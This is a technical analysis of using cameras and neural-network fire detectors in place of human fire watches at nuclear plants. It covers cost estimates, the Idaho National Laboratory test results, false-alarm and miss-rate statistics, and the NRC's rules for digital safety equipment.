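Before cameras became common for fire watch, some plants turned to other automated detection. At Shearon Harris in North Carolina, three people at a time walked the fire patrols around the clock, sniffing for smoke. One of them said he covered 12 miles (19 km) a day, including 60 flights of stairs, according to Electricity Forum's *Nuclear regulators urge high-tech fire detection*. By the end of 2010 the plant had nearly finished replacing its patrols with an automated system, with NRC approval. In Claims Journal's *North Carolina Nuclear Plant Automates Fire Detection System* (2010), an NRC spokesman described Shearon Harris and the Oconee plant in South Carolina as pilot projects, and 50 of the country's 104 reactors were due to follow.

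An appendix to the 2015 NRC report covers newer technology, including video-image detection, in which software examines camera images for smoke and flames. The method can use the same cameras as a security system. The software looks for changes in brightness and contrast, the movement and flicker of flames, and patterns and colours typical of fire. The US fire-alarm code first recognised the method in 2007 and requires an engineer to evaluate each installation against the goals set for it.

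Video detection has an advantage in large rooms because a camera can pick up smoke anywhere in its field of view, while an ordinary smoke detector cannot respond until smoke reaches it. Staff can also check an alarm on the video before anyone goes to the area, and a recording can help investigators afterwards.

But most of these systems do not work in the dark, and dirt on a lens or a change of focus can spoil the image. Steam and vehicle exhaust can cause false alarms. An engineer can reduce these by setting the software to ignore part of the picture, lowering its sensitivity, or making it wait until the smoke has persisted for some time. These adjustments respectively create a blind spot, increase the number of missed fires and delay the alarm. A plant should therefore measure the false-alarm rate and the miss rate at the same settings.

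The report's high-radiation example is a large, crowded area whose sprinklers have failed a pressure test. The plant's rules call for a continuous fire watch, but equipment blocks the watcher's view of vital cables, and the watcher would receive a high radiation dose. The report concludes that video detection would probably be a suitable alternative because it would keep doses low and give a prompt warning.

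The argument about radiation is strong, but the one about visibility is weaker. The equipment that blocks a person's view can also block a camera's, and a camera cannot move around a cabinet to see behind it. The plant would need several cameras and would have to check that together they covered every important cable. The example is also hypothetical and gives no detection times or error rates. The NRC states that listing a technology in the appendix is not an endorsement.

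Video fire detectors have gained acceptance at two nuclear plants in Ontario, Canada: Darlington and Bruce. This is a useful precedent, though US plants still have to satisfy their own regulator.

### What a mobile cart costs and saves

A mobile cart lets a plant move its cameras to the latest impairment. EPRI's *Reduce Manual Compensatory Fire Watch Costs Using Mobile Fire Watch Carts* (2021) describes carts already in use at nuclear plants. EPRI, the Electric Power Research Institute, is a non-profit that does research for electricity companies. Each cart carries cameras, other sensors and circuits that alert staff if a component fails. It usually connects to the plant's network by fibre-optic cable.

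EPRI estimates that one fire watch takes the equivalent of 3.8 full-time employees, because someone has to be available day and night. A cart costs $5,000 to $12,000, and a reactor unit typically needs five, or $25,000 to $60,000 in total. EPRI expects annual savings of $150,000 to $500,000 per unit. Even at the lowest savings, the most expensive set of carts would pay for itself in about five months.

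The savings are smaller than the staffing figure suggests. If an employee costs $100,000 a year, a year-round watch costs $380,000. Five carts would save the cost of about 0.4 to 1.3 such watches, rather than five. Two likely reasons are that impairments are intermittent and that one person can often cover several areas in an hourly round. A cart that replaces one of six stops saves little if the person still has to walk to the other five.

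EPRI's estimate is also far below Al Rashdan's 2020 figure for fire patrols, which was more than $1 million a month. The two figures may apply to different circumstances, since EPRI expects much larger savings during major work such as replacing a plant's fire-detection system. A plant would do better to count its own patrol hours than to rely on either number.

Buying a cart takes about three months, but getting it into service takes six months to a year, and the cybersecurity review can push this beyond a year. A badly isolated cart could give an intruder a way into the plant's network.

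EPRI says that plants have introduced carts under the NRC's 1986 fire-protection guidance without changing their licences. At FitzPatrick, by contrast, the technical specifications required the watch and the NRC had to approve the camera. Being able to introduce carts without a licence change does not settle how a plant should justify relying on a neural network to recognise a fire.

### What a camera cannot do

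EPRI offers the cart only as a replacement for hourly watches during impairments. It rules out hot work because the cart cannot put out a fire or take responsibility for people's safety. Several parts of a watch's job are beyond a camera:

- **Smelling smoke.** A person may smell a fire before seeing it. An air-sampling detector, which draws air through pipes and senses tiny particles, can fill much of this gap.
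- **Noticing hazards.** Fire-detection software has nothing to report until there is smoke or flame, even if someone has left solvent beside a hot machine.
- **Looking behind things.** A person can walk round a cabinet or open a door to find where smoke is coming from.
- **Taking action.** A person with the right training can use an extinguisher, and anyone on watch can close a fire door or stop unsafe hot work.

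A plant cannot drop these duties just because its detectors work. In 2002 inspectors found that one plant had stopped posting watches when it took fire barriers or suppression systems out of service. The plant argued that people added little where detection equipment was operating. The NRC found no technical basis for that argument and treated the change as a violation of very low safety significance.

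A thermal camera can do some of the searching for hazards, because it can show a loose electrical connection or an overloaded motor heating up before anything burns. The NRC report suggests such cameras might justify less frequent tours of some areas. Someone would still have to make those tours, because a pile of rags at room temperature would not stand out in a thermal image.

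## Training a neural network to see fire: the Idaho tests of 2019 and 2021

A camera can replace a person on fire watch only if software can tell a flame from everything else in view. Idaho National Laboratory built two programs for this, one that analyses ten seconds of video at a time and one that analyses single images. Both detect only flames. The researchers trained them on material from the internet because they could not stage and film enough fires in settings like a nuclear plant.

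### From coloured pixels to a verdict on a video

The program that Al Rashdan, Griffel and Powell (2019) describe in *Automating Fire Watch in Industrial Environments through Machine Learning-Enabled Visual Monitoring* works in five steps:

1. The software takes one frame from each second of video and marks the flame-coloured pixels. It uses published rules about brightness, saturation and the balance of colours. In flames, red is usually stronger than green, and green stronger than blue.
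2. It finds the regions with the most flame-coloured pixels and cuts out those that contain at least 300.
3. An image network made by Google turns each cut-out into 1,024 numbers, called a feature vector, that summarise what the picture shows.
4. An LSTM, the type of network used on the Cooper fans, reads ten vectors in a row and classifies those ten seconds as fire or no fire.
5. Each ten-second window overlaps the next by two seconds. If most windows in a video are classified as fire, so is the video.

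The team trained the LSTM on YouTube-8M, a public collection for which Google supplies feature vectors but not the videos. According to the body of the report, the team downloaded 1,000 sets of data (the summary gives this as the number of training videos), kept 663 with suitable labels, and used 70 per cent of those for training and the rest for validation. About half had the label "fire". The others had labels such as "pump", "valve" and "vending machine", but also "metalworking" and "rocket", so some of the "no fire" videos probably contained flames or sparks. The team could not watch them to check.

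For the final test, the team used 62 videos of industrial scenes that they could watch, half with fire and half without. They also tried two simpler methods. The first used only the colour rules. It classified a frame as fire if more than 1 per cent of its pixels were flame-coloured, and a video as fire if more than half its frames were classified as fire. The second was a convolutional neural network (CNN), which looks for local patterns and here processed one feature vector at a time. The CNN was right only about half the time in validation, no better than guessing, so the team did not test it on the 62 videos.

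| Method | Fire frames or windows missed | No-fire frames or windows flagged | Fire videos missed | No-fire videos flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour rules alone (frames) | 40% | 3% | 39% | 0% |
| Colour rules, then LSTM (windows) | 5% | 15% | 0% | 8% |

The LSTM may not account for all of the improvement, because the two methods also used very different colour thresholds. The other method's threshold of 1 per cent of a frame is about 20,700 pixels in the highest-resolution test videos, while the combined method examined regions as small as 300 pixels. A more sensitive colour test would have found more fires by itself, but it would also have produced more false alarms for the network to reject.

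The results by video look better than those by window because the majority vote cancels out scattered mistakes. However, a fire watch cannot wait for a video to end before deciding whether there is a fire. If a fire starts ten minutes into a 15-minute video, most windows contain no fire, so the vote misses it even if every window is classified correctly. The team did not measure how long after ignition the program would raise an alarm. A plant that acted on every window would get a new decision every eight seconds, or 10,800 a day. With something flame-coloured always in view, a 15 per cent false-alarm rate would mean about 1,600 false alarms a day from one camera.

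### What 31 fires can prove

Catching all 31 fires is a good result, but 31 is a small number. By the same reasoning as for the detector that caught all 20 of its test faults, the highest miss rate still consistent with catching *n* independent fires out of *n* is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), at 95 per cent confidence. For 31 fires:

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/31) ≈ 0.092

The true miss rate could therefore be about 9 per cent. To show that it is below 1 per cent, a plant would need 299 fires without a miss, or 473 with one miss.

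Nine per cent is still below the roughly 12 per cent at which the camera in the earlier example would no longer beat an hourly patrol on average delay. By that standard, 31 fires would be enough if the plant's fires looked like those in the videos. However, average delay is a poor guide to the few fires that burn for hours.

The 8 per cent false-alarm figure does not correspond to a whole number of the 31 videos, since two false alarms would be 6 per cent and three would be 10 per cent. The colour-only results do fit, as 19 of 31 is 61 per cent. The mismatch is probably because the program did not score every video. It needed ten consecutive frames with flame-coloured regions, and some of the test videos lasted only about five seconds. Two false alarms among 24 to 26 scored videos would give 8 per cent. If the program also left out some fires, the evidence on misses is weaker too. With 25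 fires instead of 31, the upper limit on the miss rate rises from 9 to 11 per cent.

The team also used the test videos to choose the 1 per cent colour threshold, after plotting the share of flame-coloured pixels in them, so the colour-only scores are probably somewhat inflated. They chose the 300-pixel minimum through "exploratory analysis" but do not say which footage they used. The training data contained no pictures, so it cannot have been the source.

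### The single-image network of 2021

Griffel, Al Rashdan and Boza returned to the CNN in *Detecting Fire with Machine Learning-Enabled Visual Monitoring for Nuclear Power Plant Environments* (2021), this time training it on actual pictures. The network has no colour rules. It passes each picture through filters of three sizes in parallel, so that it can respond to both small and large flames, and outputs one probability for "flame" and another for "no flame".

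The team collected 12,372 images, half of them with fire, mostly from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They randomly chose 80 per cent for training and kept the other 2,474 for testing. The network classified 95.4 per cent of the test images correctly. It missed 5.6 per cent of the images with fire (69 of 1,237) and wrongly flagged 3.6 per cent of those without fire (45 of 1,237).

This test is much larger than the one in 2019, but a random split can make it easier than it appears. People often upload several pictures of the same fire, and some may have ended up in the training set and others in the test set. Griffel and colleagues do not describe a check for this.

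The network takes about 40 milliseconds per image, so it can easily keep up with a camera that takes one picture a second. At that speed, though, even a small false-alarm rate causes trouble:

86,400 images a day × 45/1,237 ≈ 3,100 false flags a day

That is one false alarm every 27 seconds from a single camera. The actual rate at a plant could be far higher or lower, because a fixed camera keeps photographing the same scene. It may run for weeks without a false alarm if nothing in the room resembles a flame, but if the network mistakes a lamp for a flame, every picture may trigger a false alarm until someone moves the lamp.

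### How waiting reduces false alarms

An obvious remedy is to raise an alarm only after several flagged pictures in a row. If mistakes in successive pictures were independent, the expected number of false alarms would fall extremely quickly. The wait for a real alarm would grow, and would depend on *d*, the chance that the network recognises the fire in any one picture. For *k* pictures in a row at one a second, the average wait in seconds is

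(1 − *d*^*k*) / ((1 − *d*) *d*^*k*)

The table uses the 2021 error rates, and adds a faint fire that the network recognises only half the time.

| Flagged pictures required in a row | False alarms per day | Average wait, typical fire (*d* = 0.944) | Average wait, faint fire (*d* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,100 | 1 second | 2 seconds |
| 3 | 4 | 3 seconds | 14 seconds |
| 5 | 1 every six months | 6 seconds | 1 minute |
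| 10 | Practically none | 14 seconds | 34 minutes |

Requiring the network to detect fire in several consecutive pictures before raising the alarm adds almost no delay when the fire is obvious. If the fire is small or partly hidden, such a strict rule can delay the alarm for longer than the average wait for an hourly patrol. A looser rule, such as requiring detection in eight of the last ten pictures, would allow for an occasional miss but cause more false alarms.

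The figures in the false-alarm column are too low because real mistakes come in long runs. A reflection that lasts an hour produces 3,600 flagged pictures and passes any of these tests. Results on real video are more useful. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (Dumitru and Spînu, 2026) tested a fire and smoke detector on 49 clips. When a single flagged frame was enough to raise an alarm, the detector caught all 24 fire or smoke clips but also raised an alarm in 13 of the 25 harmless ones. With persistence and several filters, it raised a false alarm in only one of the 25 harmless clips and still caught 23 of the 24 fire or smoke clips.

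On single images, the filters cut the detection rate from 90 to 54 per cent, and a colour check caused more than half of the rejections of real fire or smoke. Idaho's 2019 program starts with a colour check, so its LSTM cannot correct the rejection of a real fire at that step.

*A Multi-Stage Computer Vision Framework for Real-Time Fire Detection* (2026) combines a two-second persistence rule with movement checks, zones that the software ignores and better handling of dark pictures. Together these cut the false-alarm rate, counted by event, from 18.3 to 6.1 per cent. The test is stronger than one using a random split because all the pictures from each camera went into only one of the training, validation and test sets. The movement check could be risky in a plant, however, because a smouldering cable barely moves.

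### What newer detectors can do

Recent detectors do somewhat better than the 2021 network, but the same trade-off remains. In *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, Sandireddy (2026) compared two public models on the 4,306 test images of D-Fire, a collection of fire, smoke and lookalike scenes. At the same alarm threshold of 0.5, one model missed 17.3 per cent of images with fire or smoke and the other missed 8.4 per cent, so a plant cannot copy a threshold from one model to another.

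Sandireddy instead set the threshold from examples. The method sorts the scores of *n* images known to contain fire or smoke from lowest to highest, and uses the score at position

*k* = ⌊*α*(*n* + 1)⌋

as the threshold, where *α* is the acceptable miss rate and the brackets mean rounding down. If new fires resemble the examples, the expected miss rate is at most *α*. A target of 5 per cent led to false-alarm rates of 1.2 to 3.0 per cent, depending on the model and on how it combined its detections. A target of 1 per cent raised them to between 6.7 and 21.9 per cent. At one picture a second, even the best of these figures for the stricter target means about 5,800 false flags a day.

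The rise is steep because the models gave some fires a score of zero, so no useful threshold can catch them. With the simplest alarm rule and an overall target of 5 per cent, both models still missed more than 8 per cent of the images that showed smoke without flame.

Results also depend heavily on where the test pictures come from, so a high score on one collection does not establish that a classifier will do well on another. In *Eyes on the Environment* (2025), a classifier trained on one collection was right 92 per cent of the time on that collection but only 46 per cent on another. A classifier trained on a different collection scored 99 per cent on its own pictures and at least 94 per cent on two other collections. In *A Large Scale Open-Source Image and Video Dataset for Robust Wildfire Detection* (2026), most models exceeded 92 per cent on their own collection, but results on another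 varied much more, and the best model reached 91.9 per cent.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about a picture in words, might use a fire's surroundings to tell whether it is dangerous or harmless. In *SAFIRE*, Li, Suryanto and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models on about 193,000 multiple-choice questions about fire and smoke. The average score was 61.9 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four options. The models scored 90 per cent on detecting whether people were present but only 58 per cent on locating a fire. Human checkers found only 87 per cent of a sample of the benchmark's answers correct, so part of the shortfall comes from errors in the answer key.

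Early smoke is harder to detect. In *SmokeBench*, Qi, Li and Barnes (2025) asked models whether pictures from wildfire cameras contained smoke. OpenAI's GPT-4o recognised 93 per cent of the largest plumes but only 53 per cent of the smallest, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 88 and 44 per cent. Newer models have since replaced both, so these figures are a poor guide to the best systems available now. They also cover only pictures that contain smoke, so a plant would need to know the false-alarm rate as well.

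### Conditions that can fool a camera in a plant

Welding is difficult for a fire detector because it can look like fire, start a fire and hide one, all in the same place. Developers also disagree on how to label it. Idaho's 2019 team put metalworking videos in the no-fire group, while *Research on AI-Assisted Fire Risk Target Detection for Special Operating Conditions* (2026) counts welding sparks as open flame. Its developers collected 12,000 images at the construction site of the Zhangzhou nuclear plant in China, where they simulated hot work. A detector trained to treat sparks as flame would raise alarms throughout an ordinary welding job, while one trained to ignore welding might also ignore a rag that the sparks had set alight.

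The Zhangzhou team's main problem was the yellow warning lights on vehicles, which look like small flames at night. They added infrared pictures, in which a flame appears much hotter than a lamp, and modified an existing detector. The false-alarm rate fell by 14.3 per cent. For open flames, the detector reached an average precision of 75.2 per cent. This score also depends on avoiding false detections and locating the flame accurately in the picture, so it does not mean that the detector missed a quarter of fires. The pictures are much closer to plant conditions than those from Flickr, but the team discarded badly blurred or obstructed ones, which are among the hardest cases a fire watch would face.

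Steam is mainly a problem for smoke detection. Dumitru and Spînu required more confidence for smoke than for fire because steam, clouds and grey surfaces often caused false alarms. Even people who label pictures can disagree about whether steam counts as smoke. In D-Fire, a white plume from a power plant's cooling towers is labelled "smoke", and Sandireddy recorded a miss when the detector did not flag it. A detector trained on such labels could learn to treat steam as smoke.

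Both Idaho programs ignore smoke, which avoids false alarms from steam but misses some of the earliest warnings. Electrical faults are a common source of fires in nuclear plants. *Deep learning health management diagnostics applied to the NIST smoke experiments* (Hoppman, Alhadhrami and Wang, 2023) cites research that found short circuits, earth faults and loose connections to be the most common causes of electrical ignition. An electrical fire can start inside a closed cabinet, where no camera can see the flame, and smoke may leak out long before any flame does. The 2019 team expected their method to work about as well for smoke once they had training data. The newer results make that doubtful, at least for small plumes.

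The 2019 program can fail in the dark without any visible fault. Many cameras switch to near-infrared at night and produce almost grey pictures, with nearly equal red, green and blue values. The colour rules would then find few or no flame-coloured pixels, so the LSTM would receive nothing to classify and the program would raise no alarm. The 2021 training pictures included low-light scenes, but the team did not report results for them separately.

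A dirty lens or a knocked camera can have the same effect. If someone accidentally turns a cart towards a wall, it still sends a clear picture with no fire in it, and a circuit that checks for failed components would not detect the problem. Software could compare the view with a reference picture and alert staff when they differ, but it would need to allow for people and equipment moving through the area without raising alerts.

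Internet footage can also differ from what a plant camera records. People tend to film fires that are already large, and they point the camera at them. A plant camera may be mounted high in a corner of a crowded room, so that a new flame covers only a few dozen pixels. Idaho's 2019 program examined only regions of at least 300 pixels.

### Cameras already at work

Some of these weaknesses matter less when a camera supplements other detectors. *New Applications of Video Camera Smoke and Flame Detectors*, by Peters, Ketler and colleagues, describes cameras at Darlington and Bruce in Canada for places where air currents or layering keep smoke away from ordinary detectors. Operators can check each alarm on the live picture, so they can dismiss a false one at a glance, though 3,100 false alarms a day would still be too many.

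Another approach is to combine sensors that fail in different ways. The 2019 Idaho team planned to add other fire and smoke detectors to their program. According to NCMS's product description *FireSight Robotic Fire Watch*, a commercial robot already combines infrared flame detection, video smoke detection and a fire-alarm panel. The robot meets an insurer's standard for watching an area after hot work. A cabinet door can still block both infrared and visible light.

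### The tests a plant would need

A convincing test would measure misses with staged fires, because real fires are too rare for a trial in the plant to reveal the miss rate. It would measure false alarms with ordinary plant video, since staged fires cannot show how often the system would raise a false alarm on a normal night shift.

Before either test, the developers would need to finalise the model, the threshold and the persistence rule. They could choose the threshold by Sandireddy's method, using footage from the intended cameras. A 1 per cent target requires at least 99 example fires, since with fewer the formula gives *k* = 0 and every picture raises an alarm. None of those fires should appear in the final test.

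The staged fires should include burning cables, oil and rags at realistic distances, some partly hidden. To show a miss rate below 1 per cent, the detector would have to catch 299 separate fires without a miss, with multiple clips of the same fire counting only once. An overall result could also hide poor performance on smoke, so a plant that wanted the same assurance for each of flames in good light, flames in darkness and smoke without flame would need about 900 fires. At ten a day, that would take 90 days at a fire-test site. Griffel and colleagues could not film enough fires for training, but a test needs far fewer.

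Each recording should start well before ignition and run without a break, so that the team can measure the time from ignition to alarm. The team should report the slowest alarm times as well as the average, because a persistence rule delays alarms for faint fires most. If the camera detects a fire only after it has spread to a second cabinet, the team should count it as a miss.

To measure false alarms, the cameras should run in the plant for months, including a refuelling outage, when there are welding, temporary lights and vehicles. If they raise no false alarms in *T* camera-days, the true rate is below about 3/*T* per camera per day at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that each camera raises fewer than one a month would therefore take about 90 camera-days without a false alarm. Ten cameras could reach that total in nine days, but nine quiet days would not include the conditions most likely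 to cause false alarms.

Staff should also dirty a lens, turn a camera away, switch off the lights and disconnect the network, then record how long the system takes to report each problem. The human fire watch should continue throughout these trials. Idaho National Laboratory has separately examined how a vision system for fire watch would fare under the safety rules for digital equipment, which require more than good test scores.

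## Judging a vision system by the safety rules for digital instruments

US plants already have detailed rules for digital instruments and controls, such as the computers that can shut down a reactor. In 2021, Al Rashdan and colleagues examined how well software that detects fires or reads gauges could meet those rules. They assumed the worst case, in which the vision system replaces a safety-related or risk-significant function. A typical fire watch would face fewer problems because its requirements would probably be lighter. The researchers intended the assessment as research and warn readers not to use it as licensing guidance.

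### Four design principles

When NRC staff review a digital safety system, they look for redundancy, independence, predictable behaviour, and diversity with defence in depth.

Redundancy means that no single failure can stop the system from working. A fully redundant fire watch would need at least two cameras, two processors and two ways to alert the control room. If a second system costs too much, a person could take over after a failure, provided the system reports that it has failed.

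Independence means that a failure in one part cannot spread to another. Engineers separate equipment physically so that one burst of steam cannot blind both cameras. They also isolate the equipment's power supplies and data links. A model that keeps learning after installation is a weak point because corrupted data from outside can change how it works. The team recommend disabling such learning and retraining only in controlled batches.

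Predictable behaviour means that the same inputs always produce the same outputs within a known time. Al Rashdan and colleagues describe learned models as inherently non-deterministic, which seems too strong for a model that has stopped learning. Such a model will normally produce the same output for the same picture, apart from tiny rounding differences. But a camera rarely records exactly the same picture twice, and a small change in lighting can move a score across the alarm threshold. Training twice on the same pictures can also produce models that behave differently.

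The proposed remedy is a fixed set of test cases with pass marks, plus a limit on how long the system may take to decide. An alarm rule that requires ten flagged pictures in a row could exceed any reasonable limit, because it can take half an hour to report a faint fire.

Diversity means doing the same job in different ways, and defence in depth means several layers of protection. Together they are meant to stop one shared fault from disabling all the protections at once.

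A plant assigns the system one of IEEE 1012's four software integrity levels and has to justify its choice. The level determines how strictly the plant must apply these principles. A level 2 system might not need redundancy, but it would still have to alert an operator when it failed. For example, if a camera that reads a gauge once a day fails, operators can read the gauge on their rounds until someone repairs the camera.

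### When two detectors miss the same fire

A common-cause failure occurs when several supposedly independent systems fail for the same reason. The NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024) lists three conditions that can make redundant digital systems vulnerable to it: identical requirements or designs, identical copies of software, and unidentified dependencies between them.

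Using fire-detection models from two companies avoids identical software, but both models may still depend on the same training pictures. Developers often use the same public image collections, and they cannot always tell how much two collections overlap. Many also start from the same ready-made network. If the shared pictures include no fires seen through steam, both models may miss such a fire.

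Suppose two detectors each miss 5 per cent of fires. Out of 400 fires, each misses 20. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss a given fire is

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

or one fire in 400. If their misses are fully shared, both miss the same 20 fires and the second detector adds nothing.

Real detectors will usually fall between these extremes, partly because some fires are hard for any camera to see. Suppose one fire in ten is hard, and each detector misses 41 per cent of hard fires and 1 per cent of easy ones. Each still misses 5 per cent overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, the chance that both miss a fire is

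0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² ≈ 0.017

This is almost seven times the figure for full independence, and it doesn't require any shared training data.

| Relationship between misses | Fires missed if either detector can raise the alarm | Fires missed if both must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Some fires hard for both | 1.7% | 8.3% |
| Fully shared | 5% | 5% |

Al Rashdan and colleagues suggest comparing the outputs of different models, or having the models vote, before alerting an operator. As the last column shows, two detectors that must agree before raising an alert miss more fires than one would alone, unless they miss exactly the same fires.

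Software engineers have known about shared failures for decades. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson showing that separately written versions of a program can fail together, and other work finding that correlated errors limit the benefit of voting among language models. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) cites a 2001 analysis by Littlewood and colleagues, in which the reliability of a redundant system depends on how often its parts fail at the same time.

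A plant should therefore run both detectors on the same staged fires and count the fires that both miss. In the example, 400 fires would produce about one joint miss if the misses were independent, seven if some fires were hard for both, and 20 if the misses were fully shared. A small test could mislead, because with only 31 fires, a pair whose misses were fully shared would still have a 20 per cent chance of showing no joint misses.

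How much overlapping pictures inflate a test score is easy to estimate. Suppose a model always recognises fires from its training pictures but misses a share *m* of new ones. If a share *s* of the test pictures also appeared in training, then

measured miss rate = (1 − *s*) × *m*

A detector that misses 10 per cent of new fires will appear to miss only 6 per cent if 40 per cent of the test fires are repeats and it catches all of those. The same overlap can therefore weaken a backup detector and hide the weakness from its testers.

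The team's remedies include software that finds duplicate pictures, separate test collections assembled by hand, and models with different designs and data. They also suggest rotating existing pictures or generating artificial ones, which adds files but not necessarily new kinds of fire. A rotated picture still shows the same fire, and an image generator trained on public pictures may leave out scenes that those pictures lack.

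A stronger remedy is a detector that works differently, such as a thermal camera or a person. The plant still needs to check for blind spots that both detectors share, such as closed cabinets.

### Checking a design that nobody can read

For design verification, qualified people who did not design the system must check that it does its job, including under the worst conditions expected where it will operate. They need enough time and money, and the freedom to report problems without fear of retaliation. An industry rule of thumb is that good verification and validation takes as much work as the original design.

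Reviewers of ordinary software can trace each requirement to the code that carries it out. A neural network has no line of code that defines a flame, only a large set of numbers, so reviewers have to rely more on tests. Al Rashdan and colleagues want developers to set the pass marks in advance and justify them. They think the miss rate may matter most because missing a fire is usually worse than raising a false alarm. They also ask for the full counts of correct and incorrect answers, so reviewers can also see the false alarms.

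Tests may not reveal why a model succeeds. For example, it may have learned to flag firefighters instead of flames. The team therefore recommend explanation tools, which show which parts of a picture influenced the model's answer. These could expose this error, but the cooling-water study at Salem showed that a model can give a plausible explanation for a wrong answer.

The NRC also favours simple designs because they are easier to analyse. A developer who chooses a more complex one has to show that it improves safety. In the laboratory's fire tests, simple colour rules alone missed far more fires than colour rules combined with a neural network, which is a safety argument for the more complex design. Details such as the number of layers are harder to justify because developers often choose them by trial and error. The team ask for a record of these choices and the evidence for them.

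### Retraining as a design change

The quality-assurance rules require a plant to approve and check a design change as carefully as the original design. They also require configuration control, which means knowing which version of each component is in use and who may change it.

Retraining makes this difficult because it can change much of a model at once. Suppose engineers add welding pictures labelled "no fire" to reduce false alarms. The new version may stop raising alarms for welding but also miss a burning rag beside the welder, and its overall score could still improve. If the old version missed 20 of 400 test fires and the new one misses 18, the new one may have detected ten of the fires the old one missed but missed eight that the old one detected. The engineers therefore need to compare the two versions' results on each test fire.

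Public sources add to the problem because their owners can change pictures, labels or models without telling the plant, and automatic collection tools may gather wrongly labelled pictures that nobody checks. Al Rashdan and colleagues recommend keeping a protected local copy of everything used in development, including the test data and any ready-made network. Engineers should screen new pictures by the same standards as the originals. They should also retrain the model on identical data to see whether its results stay consistent, though the team considered how to do this an open research question.

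Replacing a camera can matter as much as replacing the AI model. If the old type of camera is no longer made, its replacement may record different colours or finer detail, and a model tested with the old camera may perform differently with the new one. The team suggest storing spare cameras and computers for the life of the system, which would delay this problem.

Refuelling outages bring scaffolding, temporary equipment and many more people into view. One proposal is to use a separate model for each operating mode, but the plant then has more versions to control, and someone has to select the right one. Another is to teach maintenance staff to retrain the model, but someone else must then verify the result before the plant uses it.

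### Using commercial products

A plant may use a general-market product in a safety-related role if the product first passes commercial-grade dedication. This process must give reasonable assurance that the product will perform its safety function as well as one made under a nuclear quality-assurance programme. Engineers define the characteristics the product needs, then confirm that it has them through methods such as tests, inspections and supplier visits.

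For digital products, those characteristics include dependability. NRC's *Dedication of Commercial-Grade Digital Instrumentation and Control Items* (2022) explains that dependability is hard to establish by testing or inspection alone, because it is heavily influenced by how the maker developed the product. Engineers therefore examine the maker's methods and the product's record in use.

A camera company can usually provide such evidence, but a neural network downloaded from a public website may have no supplier to visit and no complete development record. Al Rashdan and colleagues propose comparing the developer's methods with the nuclear requirements and using extra tests, analysis or operating experience to fill the gaps. If a laboratory wrote the software without nuclear quality controls, its engineers may have to rewrite it under an approved programme, using what they learned from the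 first version but none of its code.

The NRC has since made dedication easier for ordinary digital products. It issued its final guide in November 2022 (Federal Register, 2022). A plant can now use an accredited certifier's finding that a product meets IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety equipment, as evidence of dependability. The standard's safety integrity levels are a different scale from IEEE's software integrity levels, although both are abbreviated SIL.

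This could help with a vision system's processors and other electronics, but the guide does not address learned models. A certificate for well-written software would not show that the training data included enough pictures of burning cables.

### Finding faults while the system is running

A vision system must also detect its own faults. A common safeguard is a watchdog timer, which restarts a computer that stops responding. The timer may not detect a frozen camera picture, because the computer can keep analysing the same frame and reporting no fire. Corrupted numbers inside the model can also change its answers without stopping the program.

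Staff can test the model by giving it a stored picture of a fire and confirming that it raises an alarm, but this does not check the camera. Playing a video of a fire in front of the camera tests the whole system, though the video may look different from a real fire. Gauge-reading systems are easier to test because staff can place a dummy gauge in view.

A failure modes and effects analysis lists how each part can fail, what would happen and how staff would find out. The following examples for a fire watch combine several of the team's concerns:

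| Failure | Effect | How staff could find out |
|---|---|---|
| The camera repeats one frame | New flames do not appear | Software checks that the frames are current |
| The processor stops | The system makes no decisions | The watchdog timer restarts it and alerts staff |
| The model's stored numbers become corrupted | Answers may be wrong | The stored test picture gives the wrong result |
| The network link fails | The alarm does not reach the control room | A regular status message fails to arrive |
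| The training data lacked this kind of fire | The model may miss the fire | No fault signal; a different detector or a person must find the fire |

In the last row, every part works as designed, so self-checks have nothing to detect. Engineers have to look for weaknesses like this through varied testing before installation.

The analysis must also show that the system fails safely. A reactor protection system can often fail safely by shutting down the reactor, but an automated fire watch has no equivalent action. If it stops working, it must clearly alert staff to the failure so that a person can take over. A plant that used cameras to cut its patrol staff would still need someone available at short notice, including at night.

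### Putting the detector into the risk model

Al Rashdan and colleagues found no accepted way to calculate the reliability of software. Hardware parts often fail at random, so engineers can estimate their failure rates from experience. A software flaw is present in every copy from the start and causes a failure whenever the conditions that trigger it occur. The NRC therefore does not accept a numerical reliability target as the only evidence that a safety computer is reliable enough.

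At the time, the NRC and the industry had also not agreed on how to include software in a plant's probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts mostly used hardware failure rates, then varied their assumptions to see how much the plant's overall risk changed. For a fire detector, they could include the miss rate directly:

P(no alarm | fire) = 1 − *A*(1 − *m*)

Here *A* is the share of the time that the equipment is working, and *m* is the share of fires that the working system misses. With *A* = 0.99 and *m* = 0.05, the chance of no alarm is about 6 per cent. Raising *A* to 0.999 reduces this only to 5.1 per cent, so better hardware would barely compensate for a weak model. The team cite a minimum reliability of 99 per cent for reactor protection systems. A fire detector held to that standard would need a miss rate below 1 per cent even if its hardware never failed.

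The miss rate also depends on the type of fire, so an analyst should use separate values for cases such as open flames and smoke from a cabinet, and try pessimistic values where data are scarce. If the plant has two detectors, the analyst should use the measured rate at which both miss the same fire. If each detector misses 5 per cent of fires and they always miss the same ones, multiplying the two rates would understate the risk of a missed fire by a factor of 20.

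The team expected vision systems to add little to plant risk in the two uses it studied, except perhaps where the systems affected fire protection. It left the detailed calculation to each plant's risk specialists.

### Operators and intruders

The rules on human factors require displays and procedures that help people act correctly. For a fire watch, the procedures must specify who responds to a fire alarm, what staff do when the system reports a fault, and how they handle false alarms.

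Al Rashdan and colleagues worry that operators may not recognise a bad decision until recovery has become difficult. They suggest showing operators information from inside the network to help them judge its answers. When the system reports a fire, looking at the live picture would often be simpler. Neither check helps much when the model misses a fire, because nothing prompts the operator to look. The team also recommend training plant staff to operate, diagnose and repair the system so the plant does not depend entirely on outside specialists.

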